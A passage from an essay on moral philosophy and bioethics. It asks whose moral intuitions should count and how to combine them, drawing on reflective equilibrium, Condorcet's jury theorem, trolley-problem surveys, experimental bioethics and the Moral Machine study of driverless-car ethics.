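The accountant adds much less, because his conviction has hardly faced a challenge. People may agree because they had a similar upbringing, or because none of them has thought hard about the question. Elgin has reservations about how much support agreement gives in general. Her argument depends on people having faced different challenges, so a second nurse from the same ward adds less than a former patient does, and a thousand accountants may add almost nothing. This counts equally against asking only practitioners and asking only the general public.

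A judgement also should not have to be widely shared to be considered. Daniels rejects starting only from judgements that most people accept, because this seeks consensus too early and may exclude good ideas before anyone has tested them. Baderin also requires no minimum level of agreement. She would start with the majority's judgement about a case, but give it less weight against a plausible principle if many people dissent.

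### Judgements, principles and reasoning

An ethicist who wants to include the public still has to decide what to ask people for. Philosophers differ in how they assign the three tasks that Baderin separates:

| Philosopher | Who supplies the principles? | Who supplies the judgements about cases? | Who does the reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels | Philosopher | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Wolff and de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | Philosopher, perhaps with the public |
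| Miller | Public | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Early Rawls | Philosopher | Public | Philosopher |

The political philosopher David Miller thinks a theory of justice should state more clearly and systematically the principles that people already hold. He regards their reactions to particular cases as more superficial, and thinks philosophers can legitimately set them aside. Baderin takes the opposite view and defends a version of the early Rawls's division of work. NE-RE has a similar division of work, but uses practitioners instead of competent judges of any occupation.

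Baderin asks about cases because people find them much easier than principles. Linguists ask ordinary speakers whether a sentence sounds right rather than asking them to state the rules of grammar. People who have never studied philosophy can likewise say whether a doctor acted wrongly, even if they have never tried to put a principle into words.

She therefore rejects the strongly public version, in which philosophers and the public contribute both principles and judgements and perhaps reason together. It is unclear how this would work. The philosopher might combine everyone's principles and then test them against everyone's judgements, or make the public's views coherent and then compare them with her own. Wolff and de-Shalit don't choose between these two methods.

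The strongly public version also requires the public to have principles to contribute. Baderin cites a study of how people think about citizenship, in which participants understood the concept when researchers explained it but used it less in everyday political thought than the researchers expected. Wolff and de-Shalit's interviewees had many ideas about disadvantage but blurred theoretical distinctions, such as that between a person's resources and what those resources enable her to do. Reconciling principles with cases is also the part of the work that philosophers should be best at. Expecting the public to do it largely means expecting them to become philosophers, and it is unclear how a large group could do it together.

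Wolff and de-Shalit say that they learned from their interviewees and revised their theory accordingly, but Baderin adds that they had settled its main commitments before the interviews. They added one category to their list of things people need, being able to communicate in the local language, but more often they reinterpreted what people said to fit their existing categories.

This is a convincing criticism of the method, but the added category is still interesting. The interviewees had pointed out something important that two professional philosophers had missed, without supplying a general theory or a verdict on a case. The daughter did the same in the ventilator case when she mentioned the promise. Baderin can accept this, because she limits her argument to how philosophers justify theories and allows that public opinion in other forms may help them discover ideas. In practice, an ethicist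 who only asks people to mark each case right or wrong will not learn about considerations like the promise.

### Patients and relatives

Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed people with personal experience of disadvantage and professionals who worked with disadvantaged people, rather than a random sample of the public. Baderin mentions this in a note and sets it aside. But a hospital that chose interviewees this way would talk to former patients, relatives and nurses, and might never hear from an accountant with no such experience.

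Patients and relatives know what a treatment is like for the person having it, which most of the public doesn't. They also haven't spent years learning a professional code, so their judgements can be used to test it, and they have no colleagues to protect. But a daughter who has seen one death on a ventilator may not know what was typical about it, whereas a nurse may have seen hundreds.

Lay people's judgements can be especially useful for predicting how a policy will affect people. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* suggests that doctors could provide a treatment for a set period and then stop it unless they actively decided to continue. That might well make stopping easier for doctors. A man who had sat with his wife as that date approached could tell an ethicist how it affected him, and whether he had understood on the first day what he was agreeing to. One of Baderin's reviewers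 proposed consulting people with direct experience to identify bad practical consequences of a philosopher's principles.

Their experience can also distort their judgement. Someone who agreed to withdraw treatment from her mother has a powerful motive to believe that it was right, and so does a doctor who has withdrawn treatment from fifty patients. Interviews with former intensive care patients also leave out those who died there, who might have thought the treatment was not worth it. The ethicist can partly make up for this by also talking to relatives of patients who died.

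*Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* also argues that doctors should not set a higher standard for withdrawing treatment than for withholding it if the patient doesn't share their preference for withholding. This gives patients a say over their own care, even if they are not good judges of other people's care.

### Rejecting a principle and accepting its instances

Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols found that most people rejected the principle that someone can deserve extra rewards because of lucky talents. But when people read about particular individuals who performed differently only because of their natural talents, they tended to say that the more talented ones deserved more. Baderin, who reports the study, notes that researchers have found similar gaps between abstract and concrete answers about immigration and moral responsibility.

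Baderin treats these contradictions as some reason to consult lay people. If people had worked out their verdicts from their principles, the two would have matched. The mismatch suggests that they were responding directly to the cases, which is the kind of response that reflective equilibrium requires. This is a reasonable inference about where the verdicts came from, but it doesn't show that they are right, since a concrete description may make talent more vivid and luck easier to forget.

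The study also does not show that lay people are worse than anyone else. Philosophers might give more consistent answers, but that could be because they make their verdicts fit their principles. Practitioners can be inconsistent too, as the doctor in the ventilator case would be if she accepted the equivalence thesis but her intuition stayed the same.

The finding also affects how ethicists should read surveys of practitioners. The US physicians answered a general question about whether withdrawing is typically more problematic than withholding. Their answers may be closer to principles than to judgements about cases, and they might answer differently about a particular patient. Ethicists who want to know physicians' intuitions should therefore describe a particular patient when they ask.

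### When most people were wrong

The British survey of attitudes to same-sex relationships gives a stronger reason to distrust the public's moral judgements. NatCen (2023), the research institute that runs it, offers answers ranging from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all". The share choosing "always wrong" fell from 50 per cent in 1983 to 22 per cent three decades later, and has since fallen to 9 per cent (Euronews, 2023).

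Disapproval of gay relationships rose before it fell. PinkNews' *Survey* (2013) also counts those who answered "mostly wrong", which brings the total to 62 per cent in 1983. It rose to 75 per cent in 1987, after the HIV/AIDS crisis began, and had fallen to 28 per cent in the 2013 report. An epidemic is not evidence that gay relationships are wrong. An ethicist who had followed majority opinion in 1987 would have reached a bad conclusion, and the increase since 1983 might have made her more confident in it.

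The figures don't show that training would have prevented her mistake. Many doctors at the time presumably shared the common view, and ethicists have made similar mistakes. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, recalls that the philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought he could refute hedonistic utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total pleasure, by arguing that it cannot explain the value of sexual purity. Rashdall was using an intuition as data, as reflective equilibrium recommends, but the intuition was probably a product of his upbringing.

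Elgin's argument helps to explain what went wrong. A large majority disapproved, but many of them had perhaps never known a gay couple well, so their conviction had not been tested in the most obvious way. Gay couples knew most about such relationships. They were lay people, and an ethicist who excluded everyone with a personal stake would have left them out. A personal stake is a reason to check someone's judgement, but disqualifying people because of it can exclude those who know most.

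The percentages alone don't show whether people corrected a mistake or were replaced by people with different views. NatCen's researchers had expected acceptance to grow as more liberal generations replaced older ones. If that explains the whole change, few people reconsidered their views. If many of those who disapproved in 1983 later got to know gay people and changed their minds, the new view has survived a challenge that the old one did not.

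An ethicist can't just predict where opinion is going and adopt that view early, either. NatCen's *Public Attitudes toward Immigration* reports that attitudes towards transgender people have not become more liberal, although attitudes towards sexual relationships and abortion have. She needs an argument about who is right, which the trend doesn't provide.

### Intuitions as relics

Singer believes that many common moral intuitions are left over from human evolution or from religion, and that moral theories shouldn't have to fit them. People may have kept intuitions about abortion, suicide and euthanasia from nearly two thousand years of Christianity after giving up the beliefs behind them.

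Singer's main evidence is Joshua Greene's brain-imaging research on Switch and Push. Areas of the brain associated with emotion were more active when people considered harming someone up close and personally than when they considered a more distant harm. The minority who approved of personal harms, such as pushing someone to save more people, took longer to answer than those who disapproved. Singer infers that they felt the same revulsion as everyone else but overcame it by reasoning. For most of human history, people could hurt each other only at close quarters, so they evolved a strong reaction to pushing and none to pulling levers. Singer thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that philosophers should stop looking for a principle to justify the different reactions.

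Singer acknowledges that Greene's results were preliminary and that brain scans alone can't establish what is right, but his objection to reflective equilibrium doesn't depend on those results. He argues that a scientific theory has to account for observations, whereas a moral theory is about what we ought to do, and the correct theory might conflict with every ordinary moral judgement. Wide reflective equilibrium could allow this because it lets people revise any belief, but he thinks this makes the method almost empty.

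If Singer is right, the parity argument loses its starting assumption that someone's intuitions count. But he can't do without intuitions entirely, since his own verdict on Push depends on the judgement that five deaths are worse than one. He says this judgement is different because it is a "rational intuition" and doesn't seem to come from our evolutionary past. On a closely related point, Crisp (2016), in *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, argues against Singer and his co-author Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek that evolutionary explanations threaten impartial benevolence as much as they threaten egoism. Impartial concern for others also has a long history in Christian teaching, so Singer can't discredit an intuition just by showing that it has a religious origin, unless he is prepared to give up this one too.

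A less drastic response is to keep intuitions as evidence but expect to reject many of them. *Revisionary Intuitionism* argues that people can trust intuitions in general and still reach moral views far from common sense. An ethicist could accept Singer's explanation of the reaction to Push, give that reaction little weight, and still take seriously a patient's sense that a doctor humiliated him.

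Singer's scepticism applies to practitioners as well as lay people. Doctors and ethicists have the same evolutionary history as everyone else, and many had the same religious upbringing. If physical closeness triggers the unreliable reaction, the doctor who has to disconnect the ventilator by hand is the most exposed to it, while someone who reads about the case at home may feel very little. Singer would give more credit to people who had reasoned past their first reaction, as some of Greene's participants apparently had. An ethicist who agreed with him would have to ask people how they reached their verdicts, and would give a nurse's unexamined reaction no more weight than a bus driver's.

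## How many people should be asked, and which?

Suppose the ethicist studying the ventilator question has a grant large enough to survey a thousand people. She could survey nurses or members of the public, or spend the money on long conversations with thirty people. If she wants evidence of what is right, her choice should depend on how likely the people in each group are to be mistaken, and how likely they are to make the same mistakes.

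### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem that is still the main statistical argument for asking many people. It makes three assumptions:

- The question has two possible answers, one of which is correct.
- Every judge has the same chance of picking the correct answer, and that chance is better than half.
- The judges' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

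If all three hold, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and in a very large group it is almost certain to be right. Each judge is like one toss of a coin slightly weighted towards heads. Such a coin may well land tails on most of eleven tosses, but almost never on most of a thousand.

| Chance that each judge is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
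| 60% | 75% | 98% |
| 45% | 37% | 16% |

In the bottom row, people do slightly worse than chance, so a larger group makes the majority more likely to be wrong, and the ethicist would do better to ask one person. Before she treats majority opinion as evidence, then, she needs a reason to think that people usually get this kind of question right. They probably do when asked whether a doctor may lie to a patient to save time. She can't assume the same for the ventilator question, because a bias like withdrawal aversion could lead most people to the wrong answer. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) argues that an arbitrary series of voters will almost surely fail to meet the theorem's conditions, unless those who judge better also get more weight.

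The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which is controversial for moral questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* replies that this doesn't require moral facts that exist independently of human beings. A standard that a society has already constructed would be enough, as long as the vote itself doesn't create it. Someone who denies that moral questions have correct answers even in this sense can't rely on the theorem, but may still think that people are entitled to a say.

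The restriction to two answers is less of a problem in principle. With several options, the most popular answer in a large group is still very likely to be right if each person is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. But the correct option has to be on the list. If withdrawing and withholding treatment are equivalent except where staff have promised to continue, researchers can't discover that by asking "Is withdrawing worse, yes or no?", however many people answer.

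Condorcet's model assumes that judges make their mistakes independently. List (2002) explains in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that, in this model, the probability that the majority is right depends on the judges' competence and the number of votes separating the two answers, but not on the size of the group or the percentages. Suppose both answers seemed equally likely beforehand and each judge is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority's answer is then 60 per cent likely to be correct whether the vote is 6 to 5 or 501 to 500, while a vote of 550 to 450 would make it practically certain. Hardly anyone would accept that a survey in which 45 per cent dissented had settled a moral question, and the most obvious reason is that people's mistakes aren't independent.

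### Errors that people share

People can make the same mistake without speaking to each other. The Stanford entry attributes this to "common causes", which include shared evidence, shared influences on how people see things, and shared circumstances such as noise or heat. A thousand nurses who fill in a questionnaire alone at home don't influence each other's answers, but they may have read the same textbooks, worked under the same guidelines and seen the same kinds of patient die.

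Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r, which is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when everyone always goes wrong together. If every pair of judges has the same positive correlation, n judges are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 people are worth 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10 independent people. The first hundred are already worth about 9, so the other nine hundred add less than one. If the correlation is r, no number of people can be worth more than 1/r, or 10 in this case. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied a related problem, in which sources estimate a quantity, and called the upper limits "remarkably low".

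*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, uses the same effective number to estimate how often a majority is right. By its approximation, if a thousand people are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, the majority would be right about 74 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would almost never be wrong.

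Even that estimate is rough. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites work by Serguei Kaniovski and others showing that a single figure for correlation doesn't determine how well a majority does. In Ashby, an imaginary town, people are right 65 per cent of the time on nine questions out of ten, but the tenth is so misleading that only 14 per cent get it right. In Milton, another imaginary town, people are right 75.5 per cent of the time on half of the questions and 44.5 per cent of the time on the rest. In both towns, the average person is right 60 per cent of the time and the correlation between people's errors is 0.1. But a majority of a thousand people would be right about nine questions in ten in Ashby and only half in Milton, where a single resident does better than the majority.

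The ethicist therefore most needs to know whether her question misleads most people. She can't find this out by asking more of them. In 1987, three-quarters of the British public disapproved of gay relationships, and a survey ten times as large would have found much the same thing. She also can't look up the correlation between people's errors, because researchers could measure it only if they had an agreed list of right answers. She can only look for causes of error that people share and judge how strong those causes are likely to be.

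### People who make different mistakes

The formula is still useful for comparing samples. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the errors of intensive-care nurses correlate at 0.3 because their training and work are so similar, and that the errors of former patients' relatives also correlate at 0.3. The results are based on the average correlation across all pairs in each sample.

| Sample | Number of independent judges it is worth |
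|---|---|
| 40 nurses | 3.15 |
| 45 nurses | 3.17 |
| 40 nurses and 5 relatives, if the two groups' errors are unrelated | 3.90 |
| 20 nurses and 20 relatives, if the two groups' errors are unrelated | 5.97 |
| 20 nurses and 20 relatives, if the two groups tend to err in opposite directions (a correlation of −0.2) | 14.8 |

Once forty nurses have been asked, asking five more adds almost nothing, while asking five relatives adds a good deal. The sample is most informative when the groups' mistakes tend to cancel out. For example, nurses who see patients suffer every day might give up on treatment too early, while relatives who can't bear to lose someone might continue it too long. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* credits Krishna Ladha with showing that such opposite tendencies can make a majority more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed.

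The table assumes that nurses and relatives are equally competent. If the relatives are much worse judges, adding them can make the majority less reliable, which is the best statistical argument for asking only practitioners. By the same approximation as before, a large group of nurses who are each right 65 per cent of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, would be right about 72 per cent of the time. A large group of citizens with a correlation of 0.1 would do slightly better if each were right 60 per cent of the time, but clearly worse at 55 per cent. Nobody has the figures to determine whether practitioners' better judgement outweighs their similarity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that any sign researchers use to pick out competent people, such as a university education, might be misleading.

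Citizens of one country may also share laws, a religion and a language, and many have learned what dying on a ventilator looks like from the same television dramas. A survey of a thousand of them may therefore contain fewer than a thousand independent judgements, even if it represents the country perfectly. Such a survey shows what the public thinks, which matters if the public is entitled to decide. An ethicist who wants to find out what is right has reason to include far more former patients, carers and members of minority religions than their share of the population, because they are likely to have been misled by different things.

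### Trolley cases in 42 countries

If a shared culture is the problem, one solution is to ask people in many cultures. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports judgments from 70,000 people, collected on a website known for its dilemmas about driverless cars. Between June 2017 and March 2019, visitors could also judge three versions of the trolley problem, in ten languages and in random order. The analysis included only people who judged all three versions, and only countries with at least 200 such people.

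Two of the versions were Switch and Push (which the study calls Footbridge). In the third, Loop, a man can divert a runaway boxcar as in Switch, but the side track leads back to the five people, who survive only because the person on the side track stops the boxcar.

Averaged across countries, 81 per cent of participants would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72 per cent in Loop and 51 per cent in Push. The order was the same in all 42 countries. The gap between Switch and Loop was fairly similar in the countries with the largest samples. The gap between Loop and Push was about twice as large and varied much more, which Awad and colleagues take as a sign of strong cultural influence.

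Overall willingness to sacrifice someone also varied between countries. Participants in the United States were much more willing than those in China or Japan, but Asian countries differed greatly among themselves. People were more willing in countries with high relational mobility, where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlations were between 0.56 and 0.67 and remained after the researchers controlled for wealth, religiosity and individualism. The researchers suggest that where people can't easily replace their friends, they avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy. Earlier research had found that people trust someone less if they endorse the sacrifice. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, cautioned in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to claim a clear causal link.

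The participants were less varied than a list of 42 countries implies. Of the about 20,000 who answered optional questions about themselves, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32 and 73 per cent had been to college. They leaned left and were not very religious. A young male graduate in Brazil who enjoys online moral puzzles may have much in common with one in Korea. Awad and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but say that as far as they know nobody has attempted a study like this with nationally representative samples. The results are strong evidence that such people rank the three cases in the same way almost everywhere, but weaker evidence about people unlike them, such as older women.

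### Truth or common psychology?

Agreement among people in 42 countries would be good evidence that the order is correct if any mistake had to come from local customs. For example, if people objected to Push only because one church taught them to, the objection should have been much weaker where that church has little influence.

However, Awad and colleagues think basic cognitive processes best explain the shared order, and those processes could mislead everyone. Everyone's errors would then be correlated, in the formula's terms, and asking people in another forty countries would add little. For example, if Singer is right that people evolved to recoil from pushing, that explains why the objection to Push is so widespread but gives no reason to accept it.

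This explanation is incomplete, because nobody touches the victim in Loop, yet fewer people accepted it (72 per cent) than accepted Switch (81 per cent). In Loop, unlike Switch, the victim's body is needed to stop the boxcar, which matters if the doctrine of double effect is right. So a reaction to physical force could account for much of the fall from 72 to 51 per cent, but not for the fall from 81 to 72. The smaller fall may still have another, equally irrelevant cause.

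A psychological explanation also doesn't show that a judgement is wrong. People everywhere can tell that five is more than one, using ordinary cognitive processes that are reliable. The ethicist has to ask whether the process behind a moral judgement responds to something that matters morally, and she can't learn that from a survey.

Agreement across cultures is most useful for ruling out particular explanations. If people in every country thought it worse to switch off a ventilator than never to start it, fear of one country's courts could not fully explain that view, but loss aversion still could. Doctors' answers to that question differ widely between countries, so local causes probably influence the answers on at least one side. An ethicist can at least infer from such disagreement that many people must be wrong, and it gives her somewhere to look for the cause.

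### Surveys, interviews, experiments and citizens' juries

The ethicist also has to decide how to ask. Survey answers are easy to collect but may be first reactions, and she wants something closer to considered judgements.

| Method | What it captures best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | How common a judgement is and who holds it | People's reasons, and answers that nobody listed |
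| Interview | Reasons, experiences and considerations the researcher hadn't thought of | How common they are |
| Vignette experiment | Which details of a case change people's judgements | Whether people would stand by those changes |
| Citizens' jury | What people think after hearing evidence and arguing about it | What each of them would have concluded alone |

She can improve a survey by explaining the medical facts before asking for a verdict, checking that people understood them, and letting them answer "not sure". She can also run it more than once. Davies and colleagues describe J. Richardson's method of testing ethical principles against a population's views and then refining the principles. If most people reject what a principle implies about dialysis, for example, the researchers can revise it and ask about its new implications.

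An interviewer can go further with each person. When a nurse says that switching off a ventilator feels like abandoning the patient, the interviewer can describe the ventilator with the midnight timer and ask whether she feels the same about that. The nurse might revise her judgement or explain why the cases differ, and either would bring her closer to reflective equilibrium. But an interviewer who is convinced of the equivalence thesis might press only the people who reject it. The interviewer should therefore have no stake in the answer and should challenge everyone equally.

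In a vignette experiment, researchers write two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as whether staff had promised to continue treatment, and randomly assign people to them. If people who read about the promise object more to withdrawing treatment, the promise made the difference. Participants usually see only one version, so they can't tell whether they are being consistent. Researchers could show them both versions afterwards and ask whether the promise should matter. If participants say yes, their reaction becomes more like a considered judgement, but if the difference embarrasses them, that is a reason to discount it.

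A citizens' jury comes closest to the conditions for considered judgement. A dozen or more members of the public spend several days hearing and questioning witnesses, such as doctors, ethicists and former patients, and discussing the matter before reaching a conclusion. According to the Stanford entry, discussion should improve people's judgement in most cases, because they share information and points of view that only some of them had. The benefit is greatest when the members are very different from each other, since people who think alike have little to share. But discussion also makes their judgements less independent, since they may all rely on the same misleading witness or follow whoever spoke first.

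The verdict of a jury of twelve is closer to one well-informed judgement than to twelve separate ones. An organiser who can afford sixty people would probably learn more from five separate juries, each with different witnesses, than from one jury of sixty, which might also be too large for a good discussion. She should ask members for their private opinions before and after they deliberate. If nearly everyone in all five juries moved the same way, the arguments probably persuaded them. If each jury moved towards the view most of its members started with, they may only have been conforming.

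These methods work well in sequence. The ethicist could begin with interviews, because a consideration like the daughter's promise is worth having even if only one person in fifty thinks of it. Once nurses no longer tell her anything new, she could move on to relatives. An experiment could then test whether the considerations they raised influence people's judgements, and a survey could measure how many people share the resulting judgements.

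### What may be inferred from the answers

Researchers in experimental bioethics use experiments like these to study judgements about realistic medical cases, and hope to draw conclusions about what doctors and others should do. In *Experimental philosophical bioethics and normative inference*, Earp, Lewis and colleagues (2021) describe four ways to draw such conclusions, which they call parsimony, debunking, triangulation and pluralism.

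Parsimony means giving some weight to any moral judgement that the relevant people make consistently, though Earp and colleagues say that this weight may be slight and that other reasons can outweigh it. In a study by John Beverley and James Beebe, participants judged whether a parent had a responsibility to donate tissue to a child who needed it. Their answers depended mainly on whether the parent was the only suitable donor, and much less on whether the two were biologically related. On the parsimony approach, a philosopher who thinks that such duties come from biological ties has to explain these answers.

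Debunking means showing that a judgement depends on something irrelevant. In one experiment, Earp and others showed people the same video of a child having a finger pricked for blood. Viewers told the child was Samuel judged the pain to be worse than viewers told the child was Samantha did. Anyone who argues that boys and girls with similar injuries need different pain treatment should therefore distrust the impressions behind that view.

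Researchers can also be too quick to debunk people's intuitions. If people in a survey preferred to save women over men, they might be prejudiced, or they might be worried about the consequences of a scarcity of women in their society. Researchers could check by asking the same people about a society in which men are scarce.

One failed attempt to debunk lay intuitions is directly relevant to the ventilator case. Many people say that a doctor lets a terminally ill patient die if she follows his wishes, and kills him if she ignores them. Ethicists usually base this distinction on whether the doctor acts or omits to act, so they might suspect that lay people don't understand the medicine. But David Rodríguez-Arias and colleagues found that doctors and medical students made very similar judgements to lay people. All three groups' judgements depended on whether the patient wanted to live or die,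 not on whether the doctor acted. Medical ignorance is therefore a poor explanation of the lay view. On this question, asking doctors instead of the public would apparently have given the ethicist much the same answer, though all three groups might share some other error.

When experts and lay people disagree, triangulation means discarding judgements that have proved unreliable, then adjusting one view or both until they fit together. Roseanna Sommers found that lay people tend to think a person who has been deceived can still consent, whereas the law often says he can't. This matters because lay jurors may have to decide whether someone consented. Courts could explain the legal concept to jurors, legislators could change it, or both views could change. Earp and colleagues suggest asking what the concept is for. A patient whose doctor lied to her about an operation didn't control what happened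 to her body. If rules on medical consent exist to give patients that control, that seems a good reason to keep the legal concept.

Pluralism means accepting two or more conflicting judgements when there are equally good reasons for each. Ivars Neiders and Vilius Dranseika described the stages of dying to people and asked them at which stage they would want doctors to declare them dead. The answers varied widely, but most people chose one of three stages that bioethicists already discuss, such as the loss of all brain function. Neiders and Dranseika conclude that letting each person choose, within reason, fits best with how lay people think about death.

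That conclusion is more convincing as a claim about entitlement than as one about evidence. If two groups give opposite answers to a question that has one correct answer, at least one group is wrong, however careful both were. But people can reasonably have authority over their own deaths without being right about death in general. Before putting patients on a ventilator, a hospital could ask whether they want their doctors to be as willing to stop it as to withhold it. The hospital would still need another way to decide for patients who never answered.

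## How can public intuitions shape policy without letting the majority decide?

A hospital can ask each patient how willing his doctors should be to stop his ventilator. But a pedestrian can't choose how somebody else's driverless car will treat him, so one rule has to cover everyone on the road. If the public's intuitions are to count, someone has to combine millions of conflicting answers into a single policy, preferably without adopting the majority's prejudices.

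### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, the website whose visitors also judged the trolley cases in 42 countries. Edmond Awad and his colleagues published the main results in 2018 as *The Moral Machine experiment*. They thought people would soon need to agree on principles for driverless cars, and that simple rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would not be enough, since Asimov invented his to generate good stories.

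Each visitor saw a driverless car that was bound to kill someone and chose between two outcomes. For example, the car might stay on course and hit two elderly women, or swerve and kill the young man inside it. The scenes differed in several ways at once, so the researchers needed a very large number of answers to work out how much each feature mattered. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, list the nine preferences that emerged, from strongest to weakest:

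1. humans over animals
2. more lives over fewer
3. the young over the elderly
4. people obeying the law over people breaking it
5. people of high social status over people of low status
6. people of healthy weight over overweight people
7. women over men
8. pedestrians over passengers
9. staying on course over swerving

People around the world shared these preferences, but their strength varied across three clusters of countries. Participants in the Western cluster (broadly North America, Europe and the Commonwealth) had the strongest preference for saving more lives. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster (most Asian countries) and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Central and South America and places once under French leadership. Southern participants also favoured women and physically fit people much more than other participants did.

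The participants were volunteers, and most were educated men in their twenties and thirties. Just over 490,000 people answered optional questions about themselves, and the researchers found that age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference to the preferences and never reversed one. Savulescu and colleagues are therefore reasonably confident that the preferences are global. This comparison eases concern about differences between the groups who took part, but it doesn't show whether people who would never have visited the website share the preferences.

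### Obey the data or ignore it

One extreme response would be to program cars as the public prefers. The researchers were more cautious, offering the three strongest preferences as "building blocks" for discussion, which policymakers might still reject. But even using only the strongest preferences would be difficult, because their relative strength varies by region. In the Eastern cluster, the preference for people obeying the law was stronger than the preference for the young, and in the Southern cluster, the preference for people of high status was nearly as strong as the one for the young. Someone would have to decide whether to use global or local figures, and a manufacturer who used local ones might have to sell cars that favoured the rich in some countries.

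Savulescu and colleagues have a more basic objection. The Moral Machine included no questions about whether a car should spare people of the driver's own ethnic group or religion. Smaller studies suggest that many people would favour their compatriots, and some would discriminate by race. Hardly anyone thinks cars should be programmed to act on such preferences, however strong they are.

The British bioethicist John Harris went to the other extreme and called the Moral Machine work "useless". He found it outrageous that a sample of individual preferences might determine who lives and who dies. In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, Savulescu (2025) writes that Harris thinks anyone who claims to have solved a moral dilemma must show how they weighed the considerations on each side and give persuasive reasons for preferring one outcome. A preference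 without reasons doesn't do that, however many people share it.

Savulescu agrees that a policy needs reasons, but he doesn't think this rules out a role for the public's preferences. Harris would rely on moral theory, but moral theories disagree. A utilitarian would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Some deontologists, who believe that certain acts are wrong even when they produce the best outcome, would not. A strict egalitarian would presumably toss a coin, to give all six people the same chance. A policymaker who had to choose between these theories might pick the one that suited her. The theories also rest partly on intuitions about cases, which in practice means the intuitions of a few philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues warn that excluding everyone else's intuitions would replace the tyranny of the majority with the "tyranny of the unusual few".

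Letting buyers program their own cars would avoid the choice between theories, but an earlier survey suggests that they would favor cars that protect themselves and their families. Seventy-six per cent of participants said they would prefer cars to save the most lives. But on a scale of 1 to 100, participants rated their willingness to buy a car that would protect them and their families at 50, and one that would sacrifice them at 19. If everyone bought the protective car, everyone would be in more danger from other people's cars.

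### How CREP works

Savulescu and colleagues designed CREP as a middle course. It has roughly five steps:

1. Researchers collect the public's judgements through surveys, interviews, citizens' juries or websites like the Moral Machine.
2. They screen the judgements. They check that the order or wording of the questions didn't produce the answers, that participants understood the facts and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Where they can, they also compare what people say with what people do.
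3. Deliberators compare the judgements that remain with several ethical theories, and with more specific principles and professional guidelines, to see whether there are good reasons behind them.
4. They discuss how to interpret the judgements and theories and apply them to the technology. Citizens' juries may already have discussed the issue, in which case the deliberators take their conclusions into account.
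5. They recommend a policy, which then goes through the normal democratic process.

In the third step, a preference gains support from each theory it fits. The idea is that if a utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept a policy for their own reasons, the policy is more likely to be right and can be justified to more people. Deliberators drop a preference that conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, even if nearly everyone shares it.

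| | Ordinary reflective equilibrium | CREP |
|---|---|---|
| Whose intuitions? | The thinker's own | The general public's |
| Who does the reasoning? | Usually a professional ethicist | Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, medical and scientific experts, lay people |
| Which theories? | Mainly those the thinker already accepts | Several competing theories, plus principles and guidelines |
| How much revision? | Repeated revision of judgements and principles | Limited, with no attempt to settle which theory is true |
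| What is the result? | Justified judgements and better principles | A policy |

CREP also differs from van Thiel and van Delden's NE-RE in how it uses practitioners. In CREP, a nurse is only one of thousands of members of the public whose intuitions count, but she can join the deliberators as an expert. She would then explain what happens to patients and help test other people's intuitions, and deliberators are not supposed to reason from their own.

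That division is harder to apply in practice. *CRISPR, APGAR and Cancer Screening* (2026) argues that ethical and factual issues are hard to separate in debates about cancer screening. A doctor who tells a citizens' jury that a screening programme finds "many early cancers" may leave out that some of them would never have harmed anyone, and whether she mentions this may depend on what she thinks of the programme. The paper also points out that the public hardly argues about cancer screening, although it is ethically complex. A government that used CREP only for controversial technologies would miss such cases.

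### Which preferences survive?

Savulescu and colleagues use three ethical theories to apply CREP to four preferences. Utilitarians want the outcome with the most well-being. Contractualists, in the simplified version used here, ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person in the accident they would be. Kantians hold that human dignity forbids trading some people's rights for other people's benefit. The Moral Machine had no disabled characters, so for disability the researchers used the Intensive Care Lifeboat study, a survey of 109 members of the public about scarce treatment for newborn babies.

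| Preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more lives | For | For | Against, if strict | Survives |
| Save the young | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | Against | Perhaps survives for large gaps |
| Save women | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save non-disabled people | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps for, if the disability is very severe | Against | Undecided in most cases |

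The case for saving more lives is the clearest. Suppose a car can save either one person or a group of five, and you don't know which of the six you are. You have a five in six chance of surviving if the car saves the larger group, but only one in two if it tosses a coin. So the contractualist agrees with the utilitarian that the car should save the five. The coin toss would be right on a strict reading of Kantian equality, but only 2 of the 109 people in the Lifeboat study chose it.

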